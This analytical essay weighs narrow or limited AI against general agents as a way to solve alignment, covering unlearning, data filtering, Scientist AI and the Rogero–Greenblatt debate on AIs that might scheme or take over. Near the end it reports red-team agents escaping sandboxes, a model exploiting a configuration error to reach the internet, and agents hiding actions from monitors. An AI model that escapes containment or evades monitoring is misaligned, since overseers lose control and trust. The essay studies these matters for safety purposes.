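General models have solved the hardest problems so far, but that may be because companies put most of their money into general models. A developer who wanted a narrow solver could train an AI on one subject from the beginning, remove abilities from a general model, or leave dangerous subjects out of the training data. Others have proposed limiting how a broad AI can act, or dividing the work among many limited systems.

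Any of these attempts could prove impossible, or so expensive that nobody bothers. Yudkowsky's claim about what ordinary training produces by default holds either way. But the difference matters to a government or foundation that wants a safe solver, because it could pay for an expensive approach.

### Training on one subject from the start

The best AI systems for mathematics also know about Roman history and cooking. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) used an artificial task simple enough to control completely to test whether such breadth can help a network learn a narrow skill.

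In this task, the network receives a string of ones and zeros and has to output whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. It isn't given the positions, so it has to learn them from examples. In the main experiment, each string had 64 digits, with four switches in front. Each switch had its own set of four positions. The network had to answer for one switch's four positions when only that switch was on, and for all 16 positions together when all four switches were on.

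The 16-position problem is very hard to learn directly because partial progress doesn't improve accuracy. A network that has found 15 of the positions still does no better than a coin toss, since the digit in the missing position changes the answer half the time. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. A network that has already learned the four small problems can combine their answers. For example, if the answers are odd, odd, even and odd, the total is odd.

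Michaud and colleagues trained 40 small networks, each with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, on the big problem alone, and none learned it within two billion examples. They trained another 40 on an equal mixture of the big problem and the four small ones. Of these, 27 learned the big problem, usually within 200 million examples, although only a fifth of their examples were of that problem. With a single hidden layer, 19 out of 40 succeeded, and they took much longer. Michaud and colleagues think the first layer solves the small problems and the second combines the results.

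So a network may need broader data to learn a narrow skill with a reasonable amount of training. In this experiment, though, the extra data covered only the four parts of the big problem, and nothing suggests that adding an unrelated problem would have helped. Similarly, a mathematician needs to learn arithmetic before calculus but probably doesn't need to learn cooking. A developer could teach an AI the prerequisites in order and leave out everything else. DeepMind did something like this for olympiad geometry with AlphaGeometry.

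The prerequisites of an unsolved problem are harder to identify. For a conjecture about whole numbers, a developer could include all of mathematics to be safe. Alignment has no such obvious boundary. If Yudkowsky is right that it involves AI code and human psychology, its prerequisites include much of what people would like to withhold from a solver.

Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived, and they point out that self-driving cars don't have to learn from a huge body of text. Their result is also about how much training is needed, since the 40 networks that failed might have succeeded after an enormous number of further examples.

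### Cutting a general model down

A developer could instead train a model broadly and then remove what the solver doesn't need. One way is pruning, or deleting the parts of the network that matter least for the target skill and briefly retraining the rest. Another is distillation, or training a small new network to imitate a large one on the target task.

Pruning would be easy if each skill had its own neurons. To test this, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of odd-or-even problems, then tried to keep only the skill for one family. They deleted each neuron in turn, measured how much this changed the error on the wanted family, and then removed the neurons that had mattered least. Often, even after they had removed as many neurons as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little retraining recovered some of the unwanted one. The outcome depended heavily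 on the networks' random starting weights, and in some networks pruning separated the two skills cleanly.

The team had more success when they first retrained the network with a penalty on its weights. For each neuron, they squared the weights, added the squares and took the square root. The penalty was proportional to the sum of these figures over all neurons. It pushes all of a neuron's weights towards zero unless the neuron does enough to reduce the error. The team could then prune more of the network, and they could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

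They then pruned a real language model, Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion weights, and retrained it on Python code. For a given final size and amount of retraining, the pruned model predicted Python better than a network trained from scratch or one distilled from a larger Llama model. This comparison leaves out the compute used to train the original Llama, so the result mainly helps people who already have a general model.

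Whether the result was narrow is less clear. After enough retraining, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. The model apparently had no separate set of Python neurons, or at least none that this method could find. The team also tested the pruned model only on Python, so it may have kept much of its other knowledge. They list this among the paper's limitations and add that a more sophisticated pruning method might work better.

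Other researchers do find skills in particular parts of a model. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a given capability depends on a few attention heads, the components that pick out which earlier words to use, and that disabling those heads removes it. This is useful for removing one skill, but it doesn't show how to keep one skill and remove all the others, because the heads a skill depends on may not be able to perform it on their own.

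#### Forgetting everything else

The most direct attempt to do that job comes from Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*. Earlier methods for making a model forget need a list of what to remove, which is bound to be incomplete. Sasaki and colleagues list only what to keep. They have the model write text of its own, as a sample of everything it knows, and train it to consider every possible next token equally likely in such text. At the same time, they train it in the usual way on questions from medicine or mathematics. The training minimises

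λ × (forgetting error) + (1 − λ) × (error in the field to keep),

where λ sets the balance between the two.

Disguised requests for harmful material succeeded against Llama-3.2-1B about half the time before this training and at most 0.3% of the time afterwards. The model's average score on four medical multiple-choice tests fell only slightly, from 36.7% to 36.1%. The results were similar for three other models and for the versions that kept mathematics.

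The study tested models only up to seven billion weights, and at that scale a developer can confine a general model to one field and keep most of its ability there. But a model that gets 36% on multiple-choice questions is far from able to solve an open problem. Some of the confinement also comes from separate software that replaces the model's answer with a fixed refusal when its predictions look close to random.

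The unlearned skills may also come back. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) cite several studies in which a few steps of further training undid the effects of existing unlearning methods. They conclude that it is extremely hard to remove a capability once a model has it.

Michaud and colleagues raise the possibility that the difficulty of building a strong narrow AI depends on how general models work. If a general model is good at many things because it has learned many separate mechanisms, a developer should in principle be able to copy out the ones for mathematics. But if the model uses a single method for everything, as in Yudkowsky's picture of deep patterns, a narrow AI as strong as the best general ones might be very difficult to make, however much a developer spent. A network with that method and only mathematical knowledge would look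 narrow in every test, yet it might learn other subjects quickly once someone gave it books about them.

### Leaving a field out of the training data

If removing knowledge from a model is hard, it may be better to leave it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing text on biology that might help someone make a weapon. A simple program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. The strictest version dropped all the flagged documents, about 8% of the total. Another version used a small classifier to keep the harmless ones in the last stage of training.

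On one test of the missing subject, the filtered models did no better than chance, but their scores on unrelated subjects and common sense did not drop. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on 300 million tokens about the missing subject, they resisted learning it far better than models that had been trained on unfiltered data and then given safety training.

*The Value of Not Knowing* (2026), a paper on trying to make models ignorant of particular ideas, describes leaving data out of training as effective but prohibitive. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, however, filtering the data took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. A company about to train a new model can therefore add filtering with little extra computation, but one that wants a narrower version of an existing model must repeat the whole training run.

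Rathi and Radford filtered training data more finely. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while keeping knowledge of biology. Filtering whole documents is crude because models can learn from short passages. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English pages. Rathi and Radford therefore used a classifier to label individual tokens as medical or not. In one version, they ignored the model's errors on medical tokens during training. In another, they replaced those tokens with a placeholder so the model never saw them.

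The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. The largest one trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent was only about one-thirtieth. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored around chance, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. On a more sensitive measure, how well a model predicts the text of biology papers, the models did worse as the filter removed more medicine, although the loss was smaller when it filtered tokens rather than whole documents.

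The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because many safety measures weaken as models improve. But 1.8 billion weights is tiny by current standards, and nobody knows whether the trend holds for models that can do original research.

#### What filtering can't keep out

Knowledge left out of a model's training is easy to supply later, and the model can still use it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models questions along with a passage that contained the answer, the models did well. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had a stored copy of the internet, and a solver with the same copy could look up whatever its training had left out unless its owner filtered the copy too. A strong solver might also work out some of the missing knowledge for itself, which the models in these experiments were far too weak to do.

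Other studies had found that removing toxic text from the training data does not reliably produce a model that resists attempts to make it toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small part of the data, but fails for general tendencies that don't depend on exact knowledge. If they are right, a developer could probably keep a solver from learning how to attack a particular kind of computer. But persistence, planning and knowledge of how to influence people appear in novels, court records and software manuals, and a filter that caught all of it would leave very little human writing to train on.

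Both experiments also removed one subject and kept nearly everything else, so they provide little evidence about a model that knows only one subject. They do suggest a practical compromise, a solver that knows a great deal but lacks the few kinds of knowledge its owner fears most. The same technique can be used to test whether skill at hacking comes with skill at mathematics.

### An AI that explains but does not act

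Another approach is to try to build a solver that has no goals, without limiting what it knows. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and his colleagues proposed a two-part design called Scientist AI. One part proposes theories that could explain the data and estimates how likely each is to be true. The other answers questions by taking all the theories into account.

Suppose there are two theories of how a disease works. The first has a probability of 60% and implies that a drug will help nine patients in ten. The second has a probability of 40% and implies that the drug will help two in ten. The system should answer that the drug has a 62% chance of helping a given patient (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2). It gets no reward for what anyone does with this answer. People could also ask the system which experiment would best distinguish the two theories, and decide for themselves whether to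 run the experiment.

Bengio and his colleagues also want to use Scientist AI to check the actions of ordinary AI agents. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and other software would block the action if the estimate was too high. Scientist AI could be valuable in this role even if it never solved a hard problem itself.

The design works only if the system is trained correctly. A system that publishes forecasts about banks, and scores higher when they come true, could learn that forecasting a panic helps to cause one. Scoring it only on events that its forecasts could not have influenced would avoid this but leave less training data.

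A harder difficulty is that explaining something may take planning. No system can consider every theory about a hard problem, so it has to choose which ideas to pursue and which calculations to run based on the results it expects, much as it would choose subgoals in a proof. These choices need not lead to goals in the outside world, but a Scientist AI strong enough to solve very hard problems would probably contain some kind of capable planner.

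A user could make Scientist AI, like any system that understands the world well, part of an agent by giving it a goal and acting on its answers. So the design might protect people from an AI with goals of its own, but Scientist AI's owner would still have to control who can use it and how.

Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. The major mathematical results of 2026 came from general language models and groups of agents, so they don't show whether a system of this kind could do equally hard work.

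### Dividing the work among limited systems

In 2019 Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that AI could reach very high ability as a growing collection of services, much as a human institution can do things that none of its members could do alone. Each service would do a limited job, such as designing circuits or translating documents, with limited time and resources. Some services would help to develop new ones, so the collection as a whole could learn to do almost anything without containing any one AI that does everything.

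In this picture, AI also improves AI, but through a research process spread over many tools and people. No individual system has to rewrite itself or care about its future. A person who wanted a solver would assemble the services the problem required.

Developers can tune a specialised system for its own task, much as a good camera takes better pictures than a phone. Specialised systems are also less dangerous individually. A system that excels at one kind of cancer research but is bad at hacking and persuasion would be about as useful for curing cancer as one that excels at all three.

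A narrow system can still be dangerous, since one that can only break into computers and copy itself could do enormous damage. Specialisation also means that developers have to build or retrain a system whenever the task changes, and make all the systems work together. Some tasks offer too few examples to train a specialist. Algebra has millions of solved problems, but aligning a superhuman AI has none because nobody has done it. For such tasks, the cheapest method may be to train a general learner first and specialise it afterwards, which means building the kind of general system that the narrow approach was meant to avoid.

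The group of agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem divided its work, but it differed from what Drexler had in mind because every agent ran the same general model. Anyone who obtained one agent would therefore have had nearly all of the group's abilities.

#### When the parts add up to an agent

Even a collection of narrow systems could behave like a general agent. For example, a laboratory might use four of them. One suggests experiments, another predicts their results, a third scores the results by how much they would advance a new drug, and a fourth sends the best experiment to the robots. No single system has the goal of developing a drug, but together they search for actions with high-scoring results, which is what Yudkowsky considered dangerous.

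Dividing the system is still useful, even though this objection is right about behaviour. The goal is in the scoring system, where people can read and change it. They can also inspect what passes between the parts, or put a person between the part that chooses experiments and the part that carries them out. A single network may have no such places to inspect or intervene. These advantages would shrink if the parts exchanged messages that people couldn't understand, or if the person in the middle approved everything without looking.

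The laboratory also needs no knowledge beyond what its parts have. If none of them models people, the whole is unlikely to become good at manipulating its owners. This reasoning does not extend to Drexler's full collection, which would include services for persuasion, hacking and investing because people would pay for them.

### Keeping the three properties apart by law

Aguirre wants governments to keep any one system from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy. Under his plan, the developer of a system high in all three would be strictly liable, meaning the developer would have to pay for any harm it causes, even after taking care to prevent it. Developers of more limited systems would get legal protection from this rule. The most capable systems would also need safety guarantees before anyone could build or release them.

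He would back this up with hard limits on the computing power used to train an AI and to run one. He thinks governments could enforce them because only a few companies make the specialised chips, and the chips could contain security features that help.

Limiting autonomy doesn't require a new kind of AI. Aguirre's rules would allow a system that is very intelligent and general as long as it had little autonomy. Autonomy is the easiest of the three to withhold, because developers can limit a system's tools and how long it runs unattended. The work on the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge steered, was fairly close to this arrangement.

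Autonomy is also the easiest capability to restore. A user with a copy of a general model can connect it to tools in an afternoon, whereas teaching a model a subject it has never learned takes a lot of new training. Limits on autonomy therefore depend on the developer keeping control of the model, or on laws that can be enforced against everyone who has a copy.

The limits on computing power could also stop the solver. A cap low enough to rule out dangerous systems might have ruled out the Navier–Stokes project too, and a higher cap might have allowed both. Where to set the cap depends on whether the solver needs less computing power than a successor, which is close to the original question.

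### Why agents may displace tools

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that competition will push companies from AI tools to AI agents. A tool gives advice and waits for a person to act, while an agent acts on its own. If an AI takes five seconds for each step of a job and a person takes a minute to approve each one, a thousand-step job takes about 83 minutes without approval and 18 hours with it. A company that insists on approval will therefore lose business to one that doesn't.

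Branwen also thought that agents would be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to look at, which experiment to run and how long to think about a question will learn more from the same effort than one that can't. If so, a solver without agency is worse at solving problems as well as slower to act on the answers.

Events since then have largely supported the first argument. Companies compete to sell AI that works for hours without supervision, and many customers want it. The second argument also has some support, since players of ARC-AGI-3 have to choose actions to learn the rules, and the Navier–Stokes agents could run code to test their ideas.

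However, the case for agency is weaker for some hard problems than for most paid work. If Lean can check the final proof, nobody has to approve each step. The solver can choose what to calculate and read next without being able to affect anything outside its computer. Branwen's learning argument supports this kind of agency, but it doesn't show that a theorem prover benefits from being able to send emails or spend money. An AI that develops drugs might benefit, because its experiments take place in the physical world.

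Ngo argues that tasks often require less general ability than people expect. Self-driving cars, for example, drive without understanding much about human affairs, and research may likewise not require every ability that human researchers have.

The economic argument is about what most companies will do, but a single determined buyer could act differently. The Navier–Stokes proof cost millions of dollars, a small sum for a government. Even if a solver confined to mathematics cost a hundred times as much, a state that considered general agents dangerous could afford it. But paying for that solver would not stop everyone else from building agents. To stop them, the state would need something like Aguirre's rules, and other countries would have to accept them.

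## How long a useful AI might precede a far more powerful one

Even if a government paid for a narrow solver, companies would still be building general ones. On the by-product reading, such a company could soon use the methods behind its solver, or the solver's own work, to build a more powerful successor. The danger then depends on how long that takes and how much people can get done in the meantime.

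A short interval between the useful AI and the far more powerful one matters more for alignment than for mathematics. A proof of a conjecture remains valid after the more powerful system arrives, but help with alignment is worth much less if it comes after the system it was supposed to make safe.

### Whether a usable level of ability exists

*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* describes a popular plan to build an AI that is at least as good as human experts at AI research, have it solve alignment, and then release a safe AGI. The plan is attractive partly because AI research is a narrower task than everything an AGI would do, but the essay concludes that the plan won't work.

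The AI in this plan has to be good enough to solve alignment without being able to defeat its makers. Rogero (2025), in *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel*, calls this a "sweet spot" and doubts that it exists. He was responding to a thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt imagined AIs that do what their developer wants and beat the best human experts at AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other work done on a computer.

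Rogero thinks there is about a 60% chance that such abilities would already be enough to take over the world, since the AIs would also be fast and numerous. He is over 90% sure that an AI able to solve alignment would be clever enough to wonder why it should do so.

Rogero's reason is that any set of instructions contains conflicts. Suppose a company tells an AI to be honest, protect customers' privacy and finish its work quickly. Nearly every task involves some trade-off between these, and an AI that asked a person about each one would never get anything done, so it has to learn to reconcile competing aims by itself. He expects an AI with that skill to apply it to its own motives and discover any differences between its aims and its makers', especially if its job is to spend the equivalent of years thinking about what AIs want.

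Rogero doubts that a weaker AI could do the job, and quotes a colleague who expects a slightly superhuman AI to admit that it is stumped, get visibly nowhere, confidently lead people into a mistake, or realise that helping isn't in its interest and work against them. Rogero adds that even if a suitable level existed, developers couldn't hit it with current tools, and the leading companies would go straight past it.

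He gave a 2% chance that companies will find such a level and stay there, and a reader who answered the same poll gave 11%. But the poll asked about a misaligned AI that doesn't notice or act on its misalignment, so it left out the case Greenblatt hoped for, in which the AI has no wish to rebel.

### An AI that is only just good enough

In the comments, Greenblatt accepted much of Rogero's argument. He agreed that these AIs would pose a serious threat and be hard to control while they did useful work. He thought they could take over within several years if people used them everywhere without strong precautions, and he expected them to understand their own motives. But he asked why Rogero assumed those motives would be bad. He thought it reasonably likely that AIs at this level would not scheme against people, even after working out what they wanted, and that deliberate effort could improve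 the odds.

Rogero answered that the plan itself assumes misaligned AI, because anyone who could already build a powerful AI with the right goals wouldn't need it to solve alignment. This doesn't follow because, as Greenblatt pointed out, aligning a vastly superhuman AI may be much harder than aligning one that is only just capable enough to take over the research. People might manage to align the weaker AI, then have it work out how to align the stronger one.

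Whether such an AI can exist depends on what Greenblatt calls its capability profile. Research takes many skills, and an AI can do all of it only when its weakest skill is good enough. Suppose an AI reaches expert level at programming in 2026 but can't judge which research ideas are worth pursuing until 2030. By then its programming will have improved for four years and may be dangerously good. If its judgement instead catches up in 2027, it could do the research while its other skills are only a little beyond human ones. Greenblatt expects the second profile, particularly if developers work on the skills that lag behind.

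Mathematics gives some reason to doubt this. AI became far better at mathematics in little more than a year, yet OpenAI's staff still made most of the strategic decisions in the Navier–Stokes project. If AI's strategic judgement is that far behind its mathematical ability, the usable range will be narrower than Greenblatt hopes.

The two men also meant different things by alignment. Rogero meant an AI that fully shares human values, even on reflection. He thought anyone who could achieve this in a weak AI would have to understand minds so deeply that most of the method would also work on a superintelligence. Greenblatt meant an AI that doesn't scheme and really tries to do what people intend, including on open-ended work they can't easily check. His target is easier to reach, but the AI must stay that way while it thinks about its own situation for a very long time, and nobody has yet shown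 that it would.

#### Help from AIs that nobody trusts

Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague, said he usually imagines getting useful safety research out of AIs that are misaligned and may know it. For example, a company could limit an AI's tools, have other AIs watch it, and use only the results that people can check. Greenblatt did not think this would cover all alignment research, since anyone who hands over the whole job has to trust the AI with it. But he thought weaker AIs could greatly increase how much human researchers get done before that handover.

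This helps only if more work is enough to solve alignment. Simon Lermen, another commenter, compared the problem to an excavation. If there is only sand, enough shovels will clear it, but he thinks it more likely that there is bedrock underneath, meaning problems that need breakthroughs beyond human ability. If so, weaker AIs would solve many small problems but not the main one. T_h for alignment, the time when an AI first gives decisive help, would come late, perhaps very close to T_g, the time of the first successor.

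### Passing the work up a chain

Supporters of the plan expect to reach an aligned superintelligence in steps, with each AI aligning a slightly more capable one. No system would have to align one far more capable than itself, and people would have to align only the first.

However, small risks add up in a chain. If good aims have a 98% chance of surviving each step, they survive ten steps about 82% of the time and fifty steps about 36% of the time. The risk at each step might fall, because each AI would be better at the work than the one before, or it might rise, because new abilities bring new kinds of problem. An AI that has learned to keep chatbots from offending people may be little use for checking whether another AI's drug designs are safe.

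A more serious difficulty is that some AI in the chain may be able to build its successor but not align it. Capability is easy to test, at least at the extreme, where people could ask a supposed superintelligence to earn a trillion dollars. To test alignment, they have to distinguish an honest AI from one that is good at seeming honest, which gets harder as the AI gets cleverer. A company could therefore use its solver to build a successor before the alignment work is finished. Researchers could look for conditions stricter than alignment but easier to check, though nobody has found a satisfactory one.

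Alignment research may also make the more powerful AI arrive sooner. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* predicts that people who come to understand an AI well enough to aim it will find a mess inside, that they will notice many things the AI does badly while untangling it, and that fixing those will make the AI more capable. This seems plausible for research into how models think, but less so for research on catching misbehaviour, since a test can reveal that a model lies without suggesting how to make it more capable.

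How a company divides its effort also matters. In another exchange with Rogero's side, Greenblatt considered a company that spends 5% of its resources on preventing an AI takeover. He made what he called a "really stupid guess" that people would be fine if AIs at the hand-over level did the equivalent of twenty years of work before AI advanced much further. AIs that worked 40 times as fast as people would do twenty years of thinking in six months, although experiments that depend on a training run would still have to wait for it to finish.

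Rogero thought it about 70% likely that any group of AIs able to do that much work could also outwit humanity. He also asked why a company that spends 95% of its effort elsewhere, mostly on making AI more capable, should expect to solve alignment, the harder problem, first. Greenblatt's best answer is that more computing power may be essential for improving capability but less so for alignment, where a small share of the computers might support a lot of thinking. Rogero replied that this difference would have to be enormous to make up for the uneven split of effort.

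### What weak systems could accomplish

How much time is enough depends partly on competitors. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky expected five other developers to be able to destroy the world two years after the leader can. A careful leader that runs only a weak and harmless AI would gain very little, so he thought someone would have to use an early AGI to stop the competitors.

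He also claims that no task an AI could do is both weak enough to be harmless and strong enough to stop every other developer. If people can't stop their competitors now, he argues, they will need an AI that thinks of things they could not have thought of, and weakness alone would not make such an AI safe. He adds that developers could not train it for the task by letting it fail a million times, as they can with a game, so it would have to succeed at something far from its training.

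Together with his 2021 guess that less than five years would separate roughly human-level AI from AI that could destroy the world, this leaves a short period in which nothing safe is useful enough. But the argument assumes that the solver's owner has to stop everybody else. A solver might instead find a cheap way to align AI. Competitors also want AI that does what they ask, so many might adopt the method voluntarily. That would fail if the method made their products much worse, or if even one reckless developer with a powerful enough system ignored it.

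Greenblatt lists other uses for AI labour, such as gaining a few years' delay or improving people's mental abilities so that they can solve alignment themselves. Rogero doubts that these benefits justify letting companies continue, though he might accept narrow AI for human enhancement if a treaty could define it without large loopholes.

### A worked interval

METR's time horizons allow a rough estimate of the gap between the two AIs. Suppose that an AI can give decisive help with alignment once it completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, and that a successor counts as far more powerful once it completes half of those that take 2,000 hours, or about a working year. These thresholds are only illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones or whether task length is the right measure.

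The successor's horizon is 50 times as long as the solver's, and log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6, so the horizon has to double 5.6 times. In general,

interval = doubling time × log₂(successor's horizon ÷ solver's horizon).

METR's original trend had a doubling time of seven months. *METR Time Horizons* puts it at about 3.5 months for recent models but also considers a return to seven months by the end of 2026.

| Doubling time | Basis | Interval |
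|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024, as of January 2026 | 16.5 months |
| 3.5 months | *METR Time Horizons*, for recent models | 20 months |
| 4 months | Later estimates, rounded | 23 months |
| 7 months | METR's original trend | 40 months |

The interval depends at least as much on the thresholds as on the speed of progress. If task length doubles every four months and a successor requires 2,000-hour tasks, the interval is 23 months when alignment takes 40-hour tasks and eight months when it takes 500-hour tasks. If alignment also takes 2,000-hour tasks, there is no interval. If alignment takes only 40-hour tasks and a successor requires 20,000-hour tasks, the interval is three years.

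A 50% success rate may also be too low for alignment work that people can't check. If an AI's failures occur at a steady rate as it works, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would make it 99% reliable only on tasks of about 35 minutes. To be 99% reliable on 40-hour tasks, it would need a 50% horizon of roughly 2,760 hours, which is beyond the level assumed for a successor. People who can recognise and discard failed attempts don't need such reliability, so the interval may be much longer for the parts of alignment they can check than for the parts they have to take on trust. A successor might need to be reliable too, which would raise its threshold.

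#### Models arrive in steps

The formula treats progress as smooth, but companies release or finish one model at a time. If a new model appears every two months and horizons double every four months, each model's horizon is about 41% longer than the last. About eleven models would then fall between the two thresholds, so a developer would have no trouble building one in that range. If the gap were only a third of a doubling, one model could fall below the lower threshold and the next could exceed the upper one.

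Some steps are also much bigger than others. On one conversion of benchmark scores into time horizons, Claude Mythos Preview was nearly three doublings ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. This is an indirect estimate, but two jumps of that size would cover the whole gap in the example. Rogero's warning about a small target is therefore fairly convincing if the usable range is narrow. It is much less convincing if the range spans five or six doublings, because staying within it would then be harder than reaching it.

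### AI that speeds up AI research

The calculation also assumes a constant doubling time. A solver that helps its owner with AI research could shorten that time, and by 2026 AI companies were measuring how much this was happening.

Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic counts work that Claude does under human supervision and used its own models to rate it, so the 26% is a company's estimate of its own product. Claude's share of the progress may also be smaller than its share of the work, because the tasks it leads may be the more routine ones. At that time, the company had not found a sustained doubling of its pace of progress from AI.

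An outside assessment in November found a speed-up of about that size. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on staff interviews and about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The company made about as much progress in a year as in the previous two.

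METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in Anthropic's model development. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but considers that share very uncertain. If progress is about 1.9 times its old pace, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without it would have been roughly 1.2 times the old one.

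Few people had expected so much progress so soon. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz recalls that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The unreleased models made it much harder to argue that progress had not accelerated apart from one jump at Mythos, though someone who looked only at released models could still argue it.

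#### Why twelvefold productivity gives twofold progress

Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about twelve times as productive. The company's progress only doubled, which is odd if their estimates were right.

One possible explanation is that AI speeds up only part of the work. If a project's time is split evenly between writing code and waiting for experiments, making the coding twelve times faster cuts the total time to 0.5 + 0.5/12 ≈ 0.54 of the original, so the project goes 1.85 times as fast. Even infinitely fast coding would only double the project's speed. But METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, which counts against this explanation.

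The employees' estimates may also be too high. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a staff survey, partly because its own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. The polls are therefore much weaker evidence than the benchmark scores.

The benchmark scores may exaggerate how much better the models are in general, because the index measures tasks that are easy to check. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. Outsiders can't examine most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid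 Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He also said that AI was speeding up the company's research by an amount that is hard to state exactly.

#### How close this comes to a solver building its successor

Anthropic's researchers still use AI mostly as an assistant. McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

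The by-product reading doesn't require full autonomy, since a successor counts just as much if people and a solver build it together. METR made a related point in May, when it faulted Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not met the threshold by itself.

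METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Companies may therefore recognise an important level of ability only months after passing it, and outsiders may learn of it even later. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three of the models METR assessed, and it had released none of the three when METR published its review.

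A further speed-up would shorten the interval in the example, which is 23 months with a constant four-month doubling time. If AI doubled the pace of progress halfway through the 5.6 doublings, the second half would take less than six months and the whole interval would be about 17 months. If AI sped up progress at every step, the interval would be even shorter.

The same help could bring forward the first solver for alignment, and OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI that can advance both deep learning and alignment by March 2028. But the best evidence of acceleration so far comes from tasks whose answers are easy to check. If AI speeds up that kind of work more than judgements about whether a system is safe, it will probably bring T_g forward by more than T_h for alignment, and the interval between them will shrink.

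### Whether companies can stop at a chosen level

An owner could lengthen the interval by declining to train anything stronger than its solver. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 shows that a leading company can stop, at least briefly. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It strengthened its security and resumed training on October 1 with internet access blocked. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

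To test its defences, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software OpenAI used. Some escaped isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and said the agents had found no easy way to escape while hiding their actions from its monitors. But METR and Redwood Research had found in a separate review that agents could have kept hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but neither group has verified this.

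The breakout tests are a small example of what Shlegeris had in mind, because AIs that nobody fully trusted did useful safety work that people could check. They also illustrate the link between useful and dangerous abilities that worries Yudkowsky, since an agent that can find a flaw in its container can also use it to escape. The work strengthened the container but did not make the agents more willing to stay inside.

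The pause is a less encouraging precedent for stopping at a chosen level of ability. OpenAI paused because its security had been breached, not because it had decided its models were capable enough, and it resumed once it had made repairs. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by only about 6% in 11 days, so a pause of that length adds very little to the interval. Stopping for long enough to solve alignment could mean giving up a year or more of new products.

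It would also take cooperation. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, supported him, but President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR, which was assessing Anthropic at the time, found its models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

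This is roughly what Rogero predicted, but it isn't yet a direct test of his claim. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, no company has had to decide whether to build a stronger model when it already had one it believed could solve alignment. OpenAI's pause also covered internal use of its frontier models. To use the interval, a company would have to keep its solver working on alignment while training nothing more powerful, and keep the solver away from research that would help a competitor, or the company's own next team, build the successor.
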